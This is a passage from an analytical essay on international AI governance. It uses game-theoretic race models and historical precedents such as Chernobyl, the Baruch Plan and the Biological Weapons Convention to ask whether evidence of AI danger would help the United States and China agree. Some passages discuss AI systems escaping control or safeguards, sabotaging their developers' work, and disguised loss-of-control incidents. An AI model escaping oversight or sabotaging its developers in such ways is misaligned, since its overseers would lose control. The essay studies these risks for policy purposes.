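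In this case, learning who was suffering helped agreement, because a leading opponent came to see itself as a victim. There were other pressures too. The Green party was gaining support, and once German power companies had to pay for filters, the government had a reason to want their foreign competitors to pay for them too. The evidence was also less solid than it seemed, since the forests did not die on the scale people had feared and scientists have disagreed about how much of the damage sulphur caused.

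The history of acid rain in Europe is a poor test of the veil of uncertainty. Kolstad describes a 1998 model of acid rain by the economist Carsten Helm, in which two countries have the same expectations and cooperate until they learn how they differ. European governments never had the same expectations. Norway and Sweden knew they were downwind well before 1979, so there was no earlier agreement for this knowledge to undo.

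More knowledge about who gained and lost did help negotiators later. In 1994 a second sulphur protocol replaced the uniform 30 per cent cut with a separate target for each country, based on how much acid local soils and waters could absorb and on what the cuts would cost. Britain signed, accepting an 80 per cent cut by 2010. But by 1994 Britain was also replacing coal with cheap natural gas, so Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme would predict less resistance whatever the formula.

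### What kind of learning AI evidence brings

Loss of control would threaten every country, so it is the AI risk most like the common danger in the two-state example. Proof of this risk should bring rivals' interests closer together. Their losses need not be equal, as long as each state would lose more from the danger than from the limit.

Evidence about other harms is more likely to divide states. If researchers show that AI makes cyberattacks much easier, that is worst for countries with many targets and weak defences, while a government that often attacks others may welcome it. Job losses would hurt a country that sells office work abroad more than one with too few workers. If governments learn that AI helps one side in a war, they also learn which armies would give up most under a limit. An accurate assessment of all these risks could therefore leave governments further apart on a general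 treaty, which is a reason to negotiate about loss of control separately.

Even a treaty about loss of control alone would burden some states more than others. Suppose the danger has a 60 per cent chance of being real and, if it is real, a treaty would be worth 10 to each of two states. The leading developer would give up 7 by signing and the follower only 1. While neither knows who will lead, each expects to give up 4.

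| What the states know | Net result for the leader | Net result for the follower | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither who leads nor whether the danger is real | +2 | +2 | Both sign |
| Who leads | −1 | +5 | The leader refuses |
| Who leads, and that the danger is real | +3 | +9 | Both sign |

In this example, agreement is possible early, then impossible for a while, then possible again. The supporters of waiting and their critics could therefore both be right, about different periods. The same arithmetic applies if the follower would give up more, as Salib expects China would.

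The United States and China may now be in the middle period. The UN panel's figures already show the United States well ahead in computing power, and the evidence about loss of control is still mixed. But neither government can be sure who will lead in five years, so there is still some uncertainty about who would lose more from a treaty. Waiting for proof of the danger would also fail if the leader's losses from restraint grew too quickly. If restraint would lose the leader 11 by the time the danger was certain, it would still refuse a treaty that brought it a benefit of 10, unless the follower paid it at least 1.

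Secrecy makes the early period less useful for reaching agreement than it is in the models, where all countries are equally ignorant. In reality, much of the best evidence about frontier AI stays inside companies. If the US government knew from an unpublished result that American developers were about to pull ahead or fall behind, China would have reason to distrust any limit the US suddenly proposed.

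Offering a rival side payments, such as chips, access to models or a share of the profits, would also be awkward, because a state that cares about its rank would be strengthening a competitor. Methods for keeping AI systems under control would be easier to give away, because each country is safer if the other uses them. But a government would still have to check that the methods did not also help its rival build more capable systems sooner.

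## Whether clearer danger also makes AI look more worth winning

A government can worry that restraint, like side payments, will strengthen a competitor. Scholars of international relations distinguish between a state's absolute gains from an agreement and its relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. If governments care mostly about relative gains, better evidence about AI could make agreement harder, because an experiment that reveals a system's dangers often also shows how useful it would be against an enemy.

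### Why states might mind the gap

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states have no authority above them to protect them, so each has to watch whether its partners are getting stronger. A state may therefore turn down an agreement that would make it better off because its partner would gain more. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

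Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applies the formula to a state that would gain 25 from an agreement while its partner gained 60. With k at 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it barely accepts, and with k above about 0.71 it would refuse. Lieshout's more important objection is that a state should compare an agreement with what would happen without one. It may hate that an ally gains more than it does and still join that ally against a common enemy that would otherwise destroy it. Loss of control over AI could be a common threat of this kind, if both governments believed in it.

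It also matters where k comes from. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern about the gap to the constraints they face, not to their preferences. In Powell's model, cooperation breaks down if the state that gained more could use its advantage to conquer the other without losing too much in the war. If war would be too destructive for that, the gap is harmless and both states take what they can get. A blog post on the debate, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), concludes that a state's concern about relative gains results from how threatened it is.

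If Powell is right, evidence about AI can change k. Suppose researchers showed that a country with better AI could find its rival's nuclear submarines. Both governments would have more reason to care who was ahead in AI. As long as each side's nuclear weapons are secure, a lead in AI is harder to use for conquest, though it could still matter. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states whose arms affect how they settle disputes, as well as whether they can deter an attack or take territory.

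The blog post adds that rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate because each can punish cheating the next time they meet, but that this no longer works if one side can eliminate the other. A government that expected the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else couldn't count on being able to punish cheating later.

The number of states also matters. Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but much less among several. Suppose two states out of ten sign an agreement that brings one of them 2 and the other 4. The state that gets 2 falls behind its partner by 2 but pulls ahead of each of the eight outsiders by 2, so on average its position improves. With only two states, there are no outsiders to pull ahead of. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided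 the realists' arguments, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not depend on those assumptions (*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Snidal's result is discouraging for AI, which has two leading powers. Having few states reduces free-riding, as Barrett's threshold examples showed, but it makes their relative position matter more.

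### When the prize grows with the danger

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. If two governments both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains D and its rival loses D, and with probability *q* there is a catastrophe in which each loses a further L.

The lone racer's payoff is then D − *q*L on average, and its rival's is −D − *q*L. The gap between them is 2D in the racer's favour, so by Grieco's formula the racer's utility is D(1 + 2k) − *q*L. A government that expects its rival to hold back will do the same if racing would bring it no more than 0, that is, if

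*q*L ≥ D(1 + 2k).

The catastrophe hurts both sides equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them. A government that cares about rank therefore gives extra weight to the prize but not to the danger. In the table, L is 100.

| What the governments believe | *q* | D | k | Expected shared loss | Value of racing alone, before that loss | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is small | 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | No |
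| The danger is larger | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The danger and the prize are both larger | 0.3 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 | No |
| The danger is larger and rank matters | 0.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | No |

Between the first row and the third, the expected loss triples while the prize only doubles, but restraint still fails because both grow by 20 and the loss started 10 lower. So clearer evidence helps only if it raises the expected shared loss above the prize, after counting any increase in the prize itself. With D at 40, restraint requires a *q* of at least 0.4, or at least 0.8 if k is also 0.5.

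Snidal argues that relative gains matter much less when the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In this model, that holds for the assurance game in the second row only if the danger exceeds the prize by a wide margin. When *q* is 0.3, any k above 0.25 turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, whereas when *q* is 0.8, k would have to exceed 1.5.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a starker model, in which each country's security is its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The paper concludes that both countries will cut their work on preventing misalignment to the minimum. Grieco's formula takes the same form if the coefficient is k/(1 + k). But catastrophe doesn't appear in this measure of security, so no evidence of danger could change what a country in the model does. The paper justifies this by saying that domination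 by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. That may describe how governments think today, but the dispute is over whether evidence could change their thinking.

Roussel and colleagues do include the catastrophe, and their formulas show how bad it would have to be for states to pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If two equally capable states compete and the winner takes everything, each prefers a joint pause to racing alone once the catastrophe would do it harm of about 1.6. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, harm of about 0.8 is enough. A state would pause while its rival raced only if it put the harm at about 8.9 or more.

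The outcome is different if one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses, and the harm from a catastrophe is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races, and would keep racing against a paused leader until it put the harm at about 3.6. As the evidence became clearer, the leader would therefore be willing to pause first, and the follower would see that pause as a chance to overtake. This result reverses the usual worry that the leader has too much to give up, but it depends on the leader keeping most of its advantage while it pauses.

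In this model, the result that certainty that superintelligence can be built encourages racing depends on a term that controls how much a given lead improves a state's chance of winning. Because somebody always wins in the model, the term seems to represent uncertainty about who will win more than uncertainty about whether anybody can. Doubling the term lowers the 1.6 in the example to about 0.8. Evidence that more computing power reliably brings victory would make restraint harder, even if everyone already believed superintelligence was possible.

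### What rivals know about each other

Research on AI's dangers can also reveal how close the competitors are. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which could improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams, or more enmity between them, could increase the risk of disaster. The researchers were surprised to find that the risk also grew when the teams knew more about each other.

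A case with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each team also chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its system will be safe if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus care wins. Suppose each team thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows either capability, both choose a care of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because with any more the follower could overtake it by being reckless. Two random capabilities are a third apart on average, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. Most of the danger comes from close races. The chance of disaster is 95 per cent if the teams know they are 0.05 apart and 20 per cent if they know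 they are 0.8 apart.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager analysed a more general model of technology races. In their account, rivals may relax if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. Evidence that the United States and China are nearly level could therefore raise the risk, even if both governments had just become more worried about losing control of AI.

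Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take a more favourable view of openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves. When it is high, only pacing is stable.

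In their equations, a bigger prize also means that the risk of disaster must be higher before firms do better by holding back. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research earn more if both race than if both keep pace with that research, unless racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 5 per cent a year. If profits would instead grow by 20 per cent a year, the risk would have to be at least 10 per cent. Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to keep holding back, but they may still race even when it advances almost as fast as they can.

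Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The models reach different conclusions about information mainly because teams in the older one choose their level of care once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Governments keeping an agreement for years would be more like those firms, so they would want to see each other's progress. Before there is an agreement, news that a rival has almost caught up could do the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Researchers could try to publish how often a system escapes control but not what else it can do. This is hard because anyone who reads that a system broke out of a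 secure computer also learns that it is good at breaking into secure computers.

### The atomic bomb and biological weapons

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 left no doubt about their power. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission on controlling atomic energy. That June Bernard Baruch presented the American plan, under which an international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of the work, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

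Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

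Evidence of the atomic bomb's power led the UN General Assembly to ask for international control, but it also led the Soviet Union to speed up its own bomb programme. The historian David Holloway recounts that in August 1945 Stalin told the physicist Igor Kurchatov and the munitions minister that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and asked them to build a bomb as quickly as possible.

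In the model's terms, Hiroshima was mostly evidence of a large D, because it showed what a country with the bomb could do to a country without it. The shared loss was still a forecast, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and nobody could retaliate in kind. Many scientists warned that an arms race would eventually endanger everyone, but they could not yet demonstrate it. The Baruch Plan is therefore a good example of negotiation after evidence has raised the prize, but a poor test of what governments do when they have proof of a shared danger. The plan might have failed anyway, because Moscow objected to foreign inspectors and had little reason to trust an arrangement under which its rival would be the last to disarm.

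Biological weapons seem to be the opposite case. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and limited American research to defence. His advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country that had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972. It had no inspections, and the United States had already decided to comply.

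The military advantage of germ weapons was small partly because other countries could have copied them. American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs could kill people over very large areas. Opponents such as the biologist Matthew Meselson argued that it was not in the United States' interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that much weaker countries could then make. Their argument implied that the United States had less reason to develop germ weapons if they were more effective.

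Soviet leaders judged the value of biological weapons differently. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued. Only the United States had its own reasons to comply, and without inspections cheating was easy to hide.

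The two cases fit the claim that states give up weapons they expect to gain little from, but they cannot prove it because they differed in many other ways. The Baruch Plan would have put a whole industry under international ownership at the start of the Cold War, whereas the 1972 convention required much less and came when relations were improving.

AI resembles the bomb in how much countries expect to gain from it, and unlike germ weapons, it also has enormous civilian uses. It could resemble germ weapons in how quickly others would catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. A lead of one generation might not be enough, and a country might need something like the thirtieth level of capability while its rivals were at the fifteenth. Rivals could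 also sabotage the data centres that run the leading model, or steal the model itself, since major developers probably can't yet keep out a determined foreign state. If so, D is smaller than many officials think, and evidence that leads disappear quickly would encourage restraint as much as evidence of danger would. But each of these obstacles might shrink as AI improves, and AI could help the leading country defend its models and data centres.

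### How the two governments describe AI

Official statements in both countries treat AI as both a danger and a field to lead in, often in the same document. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum whose title mentions both advancing American leadership in AI and fostering its safety. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons. The plan's main title is *Winning the Race*, and it calls victory for the United States and its allies "imperative" in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote.

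Chinese leaders have also paired warnings about AI with calls to lead in it. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for attention to AI's risks, so that the technology would stay safe and controllable. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and urged China to become self-reliant and gain the initiative.

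This is weak evidence of how either government would weigh opportunity against risk, because officials mention both with almost any important technology. The dangers in the American plan are informative, though, because a system that can help an attacker break into a power grid can also help the United States do it. When a government learns of this kind of danger, it also learns of a possible weapon. Evidence that operators cannot direct a system has no such use, except to someone who thinks the problem is solvable and wants to solve it first.

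In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States and China are yet racing to superintelligence. They quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government set on winning would be unlikely to do. They also find that China's public statements and actions don't clearly show that it is trying to get there first. They say much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the Chinese threat. If they are right, k and D may be lower in practice than the slogans suggest, though a government could also race in secret.

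Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief in superintelligence currently restrains both China and the United States. Policymakers who dismiss it as science fiction may neglect the risk of losing control of it, but they also have no reason to fight a war over it. Clearer evidence could change both attitudes. Rendall and colleagues think that either country might risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Such rapid improvement would be striking evidence of danger and would also give the other country a reason to attack.

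### The argument that nobody can win

Opponents of racing reply that a country gains no advantage by building a system nobody can control. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race undermine the case for it. If superintelligence is powerful enough to bring lasting dominance, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape its makers' control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. It could give one country a huge lead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its systems, and with it any advantage.

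The illustrative model can include this reply. So far the lone racer has collected D whether or not there was a catastrophe. If it collects D only when it keeps control, and both sides lose L when it does not, restraint holds if

*q*L ≥ (1 − *q*)D(1 + 2k).

At a *q* of 0.3, restraint now holds in the two cases where it had failed. When D is 40 and k is 0, the expected loss of 30 exceeds the expected prize of 28. Restraint also holds when D is 20 and k is 0.5. As *q* approaches 1, it holds however large the prize is and however much the government cares about rank. The reply is strong when catastrophe is likely, but at a *q* of 0.1 it barely changes the calculation.

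At moderate risks of catastrophe, how much a state values winning the AI race still affects whether it will keep an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0, and considers a state that values winning at 2. Suppose losing the race is also worth 0. If inspectors catch cheating quickly, the first state to defect has about an even chance of winning, and any risk of catastrophe makes defecting worse than keeping the agreement. If slow detection gives the defector a 90 per cent chance of winning, the risk has to be at least 44 per cent to deter defection. If better evidence leads the state to value winning at 4, the required risk rises to 50 per cent with quick detection and 72 per cent with slow detection.

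The reply is weaker when a race is already under way. A government may accept that it can't win safely and still fear that its rival will win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in such a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind, and compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

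In the illustrative model, the decision then depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Suppose D is 40, k is 0, the rival's race alone carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and neither side gains a lead if both race. A government that stays out loses 28 on average in position. If joining raises the risk to 40 per cent, the expected loss from catastrophe rises by only 10, so the government joins. If joining raises the risk to 60 per cent, that loss rises by 30 and the government stays out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that a country which holds back makes its opponent less likely to do so. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race.

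To make the reply convincing, researchers would have to show that a system powerful enough to defeat a rival would also be likely to escape control, because a government has little reason to give up a system that is both powerful and obedient. It would help to know whether control gets harder as systems become more capable. Suppose researchers tested several generations of models, each with the best safeguards available to it, and found that every new generation escaped its safeguards more often. A government planning to win with a later generation would have to explain why that one would be different. If escapes became rarer, racing would look safer and the reply would be much weaker.

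The failures would also have to hurt the country that built the system. Some officials might see a model that ignored its operators but attacked only foreign computers as a weapon that needs adjusting. It would be harder to see an advantage in a model that sabotaged its own developer's work and did so again when a laboratory in the rival country ran the same test.

Progress in safety research could make winning more attractive, because in the last formula a lower *q* reduces the expected loss from catastrophe and raises the chance of keeping the prize. With D at 40 and k at 0, restraint holds at a *q* of 0.3 but fails if better control methods lower *q* to 0.2, because the expected loss is then 20 and the expected prize is 32. Both governments might then be right that AI had become safer, yet lack enough reason to avoid a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

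## Disasters and near-disasters as evidence

Many people who doubt that research will move governments to act expect an accident to do so. They call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Wilkinson and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, argues more strongly that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". It points to climate change, where scientists broadly agree and the harm builds up slowly, yet governments find it hard to act.

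A disaster can alert voters and heads of government to a risk on the same day, even if it teaches experts little. Nuclear engineers knew before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 that a reactor could release radioactive material across a border, but a report on such a risk mainly reaches the officials whose job is to read it. Wilkinson and colleagues add that leaders have to decide faster in a crisis, and that people who could normally veto a decision lose some of their power to do so. A public disaster also helps create common knowledge, because each government can see that its rival has seen it, though they may still disagree about what it means.

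### Why the opening is short

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change in terms of three streams, which develop largely independently of each other:

- **Problem:** people come to see a condition as something the government must deal with.
- **Policy:** specialists work out solutions that are technically feasible and affordable.
- **Politics:** elections, lobbying and the public mood make leaders more or less willing to act.

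A large change becomes likely when a problem, a solution and favorable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster supplies the problem and may change the politics for a while, but it doesn't supply a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone has time to design a solution from scratch, so someone must have prepared one in advance. They write that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them. Opponents of change also recover as the emergency passes.

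AI may already have had one such window. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI's abilities obvious to people who had never thought about them. A year later, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss AI safety, and several set up safety institutes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* recounts that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the next big summit was about "AI Action". Many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show.

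### What governments agreed after seven shocks

| Event | What governments agreed internationally | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A hotline between Washington and Moscow, then a ban on nuclear tests except underground | 8 and 10 months |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 1979 | No treaty, but voluntary safety reviews and guidelines | 3 to 5 years |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Two conventions, on reporting accidents and on helping afterwards | 5 months |
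| Financial crisis, September 2008 | The Financial Stability Board, then the Basel III rules on bank capital | 7 months and just over 2 years |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | A non-binding action plan | 6 months |
| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | Little beyond support for existing norms | – |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | A pandemic agreement, not yet in force | Over 5 years |

Chernobyl is the usual example of a disaster that led quickly to treaties. Soviet officials kept the accident quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's board called a meeting of experts on 21 May. Delegates from 62 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began work in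 Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on the texts of two treaties by 15 August. Governments adopted them on 26 September.

The delegates finished ten days before the Soviet Union gave its full account of the accident at another meeting in Vienna. They could agree that the neighbours should have been told without knowing why the reactor had exploded. They could also draw on work that followed the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. That accident released little radiation and led mainly to reforms in the United States, but the IAEA reviewed its own emergency plans afterwards. In 1982, American and Soviet experts both attended a meeting that asked for guidelines on emergency assistance. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) covered who would direct foreign helpers, who would pay them and who would be liable for damage. The guidelines were not binding, but they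 gave the negotiators of 1986 a starting point.

The two conventions require fairly little. The first requires a country to report an accident immediately if it could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It covers a list of facility types that includes reactors but not nuclear weapons, and reporting other accidents is optional. The second requires a country that receives a request for help to say promptly whether it can give any. Neither convention restricts how a country designs or runs its reactors, or how many it builds. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does deal with how countries run reactors, followed only in 1994, and according to its preamble it commits them to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards. An AI treaty modelled on the 1986 conventions would usefully require a country to warn others when a system escaped, but would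 leave the country free to build the system.

Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents, and the IAEA was better prepared than in 1986, but governments adopted only a voluntary plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that old reactors be upgraded towards the safety objectives for new ones. The parties could not agree on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration in 2015 instead.

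Of the cases in the table, the financial crisis led to the costliest rules for a powerful industry. Basel III made banks hold more capital against losses. It built on rules that bank supervisors had first agreed in 1988. Wilkinson and colleagues say the response was quick because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, through a mechanism that officials understood, and because central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. But Basel III is a standard that countries write into their own laws, and a government has a selfish reason to do so, since it may have to rescue its own banks. Governments were therefore in a position closer to that of the United States on ozone than to that of rivals in a race.

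The WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Britain reorganized its defences, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame on the lack of any institution with the authority to act. They credit the attack with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, although governments had been developing such norms at the UN since 2015. Another explanation for the lack of new limits is that the leading powers did not want to give up hacking tools like the one WannaCry used to spread, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

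COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of the full toll run from 19 to 36 million. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. They cannot sign the treaty until they finish an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they will get in return. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that they still disagreed in July about how far the annex itself should set the terms of contracts with manufacturers. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports a September warning from one of the treaty's architects. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*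 (2026) confirms that in November the target was still May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest precedent for the hope that a near-disaster would restrain the United States and China. Two hostile powers came close to nuclear war, and within ten months both had agreed to a treaty limiting their own weapons programmes. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so they already had a solution to adopt, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without sending inspectors. But the treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

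### The conditions that recur

When governments reached agreement quickly, five conditions were often present: the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, an institution was ready to bring governments together, a remedy was available, and the main powers' interests aligned.

These conditions explain most of the differences. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad, and the United States could fix what had gone wrong by changing its own rules. Cybersecurity had no equivalent of the IAEA when WannaCry struck. COVID-19 crossed every border and the WHO already existed, but governments quarrelled over where the virus had come from, and rich and poor countries wanted different things from a treaty. Fukushima had a clear cause and a capable institution, but most of the damage was in Japan, and a binding rule would have been expensive for countries with old reactors.

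This explanation depends heavily on the last condition, which is close to circular. If governments sign a treaty, one can always say afterwards that their interests must have been aligned. To predict anything, one would have to judge those interests before the shock. For AI, that means judging whether the US and Chinese governments would want the same limit the day after an accident, when each would still be worried about the other's lead.

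### How far to trust the examples

People discuss Chernobyl partly because it led to treaties. Suppose that only 10 in 100 shocks lead to an international agreement, and that people remember all 10 of these but only 10 of the other 90. Half of the shocks they remember would then have led to agreements, five times the true rate. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 killed more than 11,000 people and produced many calls for better preparation but no new treaty, and it seldom appears in arguments that crises lead to agreements.

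*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examines 85 countries that rated their own disaster policies between 2007 and 2015, rather than a selection of famous cases. It tests whether countries with more frequent or more severe disasters in the first half of that period improved their policies more in the second half. In general they did not, and if anything they improved slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually heavy losses by their own standards, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan reported almost none.

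The study covers national policies for floods, storms and earthquakes, which governments have known about for centuries, and it relies on governments' assessments of their own work. A new kind of disaster might change more minds, and some countries may have needed longer than four years to respond. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a worse disaster brings a better response.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a shock's severity from the effect of earlier preparation. Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island, and it also came after the IAEA had written its guidelines. Either difference might explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Fukushima suggests that preparation isn't enough, but by then governments had already made the easier agreements. With seven cases and five conditions, one can find a plausible explanation for nearly any outcome. The conditions are more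 useful as a list of things to prepare than for forecasting whether a treaty will follow.

### How a shock can make agreement harder

A disaster gives governments someone to blame. Wilkinson and colleagues think cooperation on COVID-19 failed partly because of disputes over the virus's origin, and also because trust in experts was low and governments were determined to secure vaccines for their own citizens first. If an American AI system damaged Chinese infrastructure, the Chinese government might demand limits on American companies and see no reason to accept any itself.

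Fear of blame also leads to secrecy. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union and contaminated a large area, but the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, so the accident could not serve as a public warning. Chernobyl was harder to hide because winds carried radioactive material to Sweden, where it was detected. An AI accident inside a company's own computers might leave nothing for outsiders to detect.

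A government can conclude from a near-disaster that it should have been stronger. After Soviet leaders had to withdraw their missiles from Cuba, they spent much of the following decade catching up with the United States in long-range missiles.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of a race to artificial general intelligence to argue that a warning shot may have no effect or may speed up the race. If a disaster would harm both sides equally whoever caused it, greater fear of disaster doesn't change the advantage of being first. But if each side thinks its own system is safer, that fear makes being first more attractive. Suppose a government puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent if it wins the race and 40 per cent if its rival does. If it rates the harm from a disaster at 50, winning lowers its expected harm by 10. If an accident persuades it to raise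 that rating to 100, winning lowers its expected harm by 20, and its rival can reason the same way.

The argument depends on comparing winning the race with coming second. If both sides can also hold back, a greater fear of disaster makes holding back more attractive too, as in the assurance game. The model is therefore reasonable for a race that neither side thinks it can stop, but poorly suited to a negotiation. Even within the model, a warning shot can help if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm.

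### Why the cause of an AI accident is harder to establish

Instruments can identify radioactive material and trace it to a reactor, but Finke notes that with AI it may be unclear whether to attribute harm to a system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. When someone meant to do harm, the obvious response is to catch them and tighten the safeguards, which doesn't require an agreement to limit frontier AI.

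*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that supports an immediate halt to more capable AI, considers which disasters people would blame on AI. A pandemic would be terrifying, but it might be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and a virus designed with AI's help might look like any other. The company that ran the model could search its records, if it had kept them and was willing to reveal what it found. But a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a model that no company was monitoring. A cyberattack is somewhat easier to attribute to AI, because AI agents can write and change code faster than people can.

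Loss-of-control accidents are also hard to verify, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack might claim that its system had escaped. A rival would have to examine the developer's records to tell the difference, and companies and governments want to keep those records secret. The rival might also suspect that somebody had staged the accident. Finke raises this possibility for a treaty already in force, where someone who wanted to keep its limits might cause incidents to prevent the parties from relaxing them. Before a treaty exists, China could suspect that an American accident was a pretext for limits that suited the United States.

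### Whether a visible accident would help

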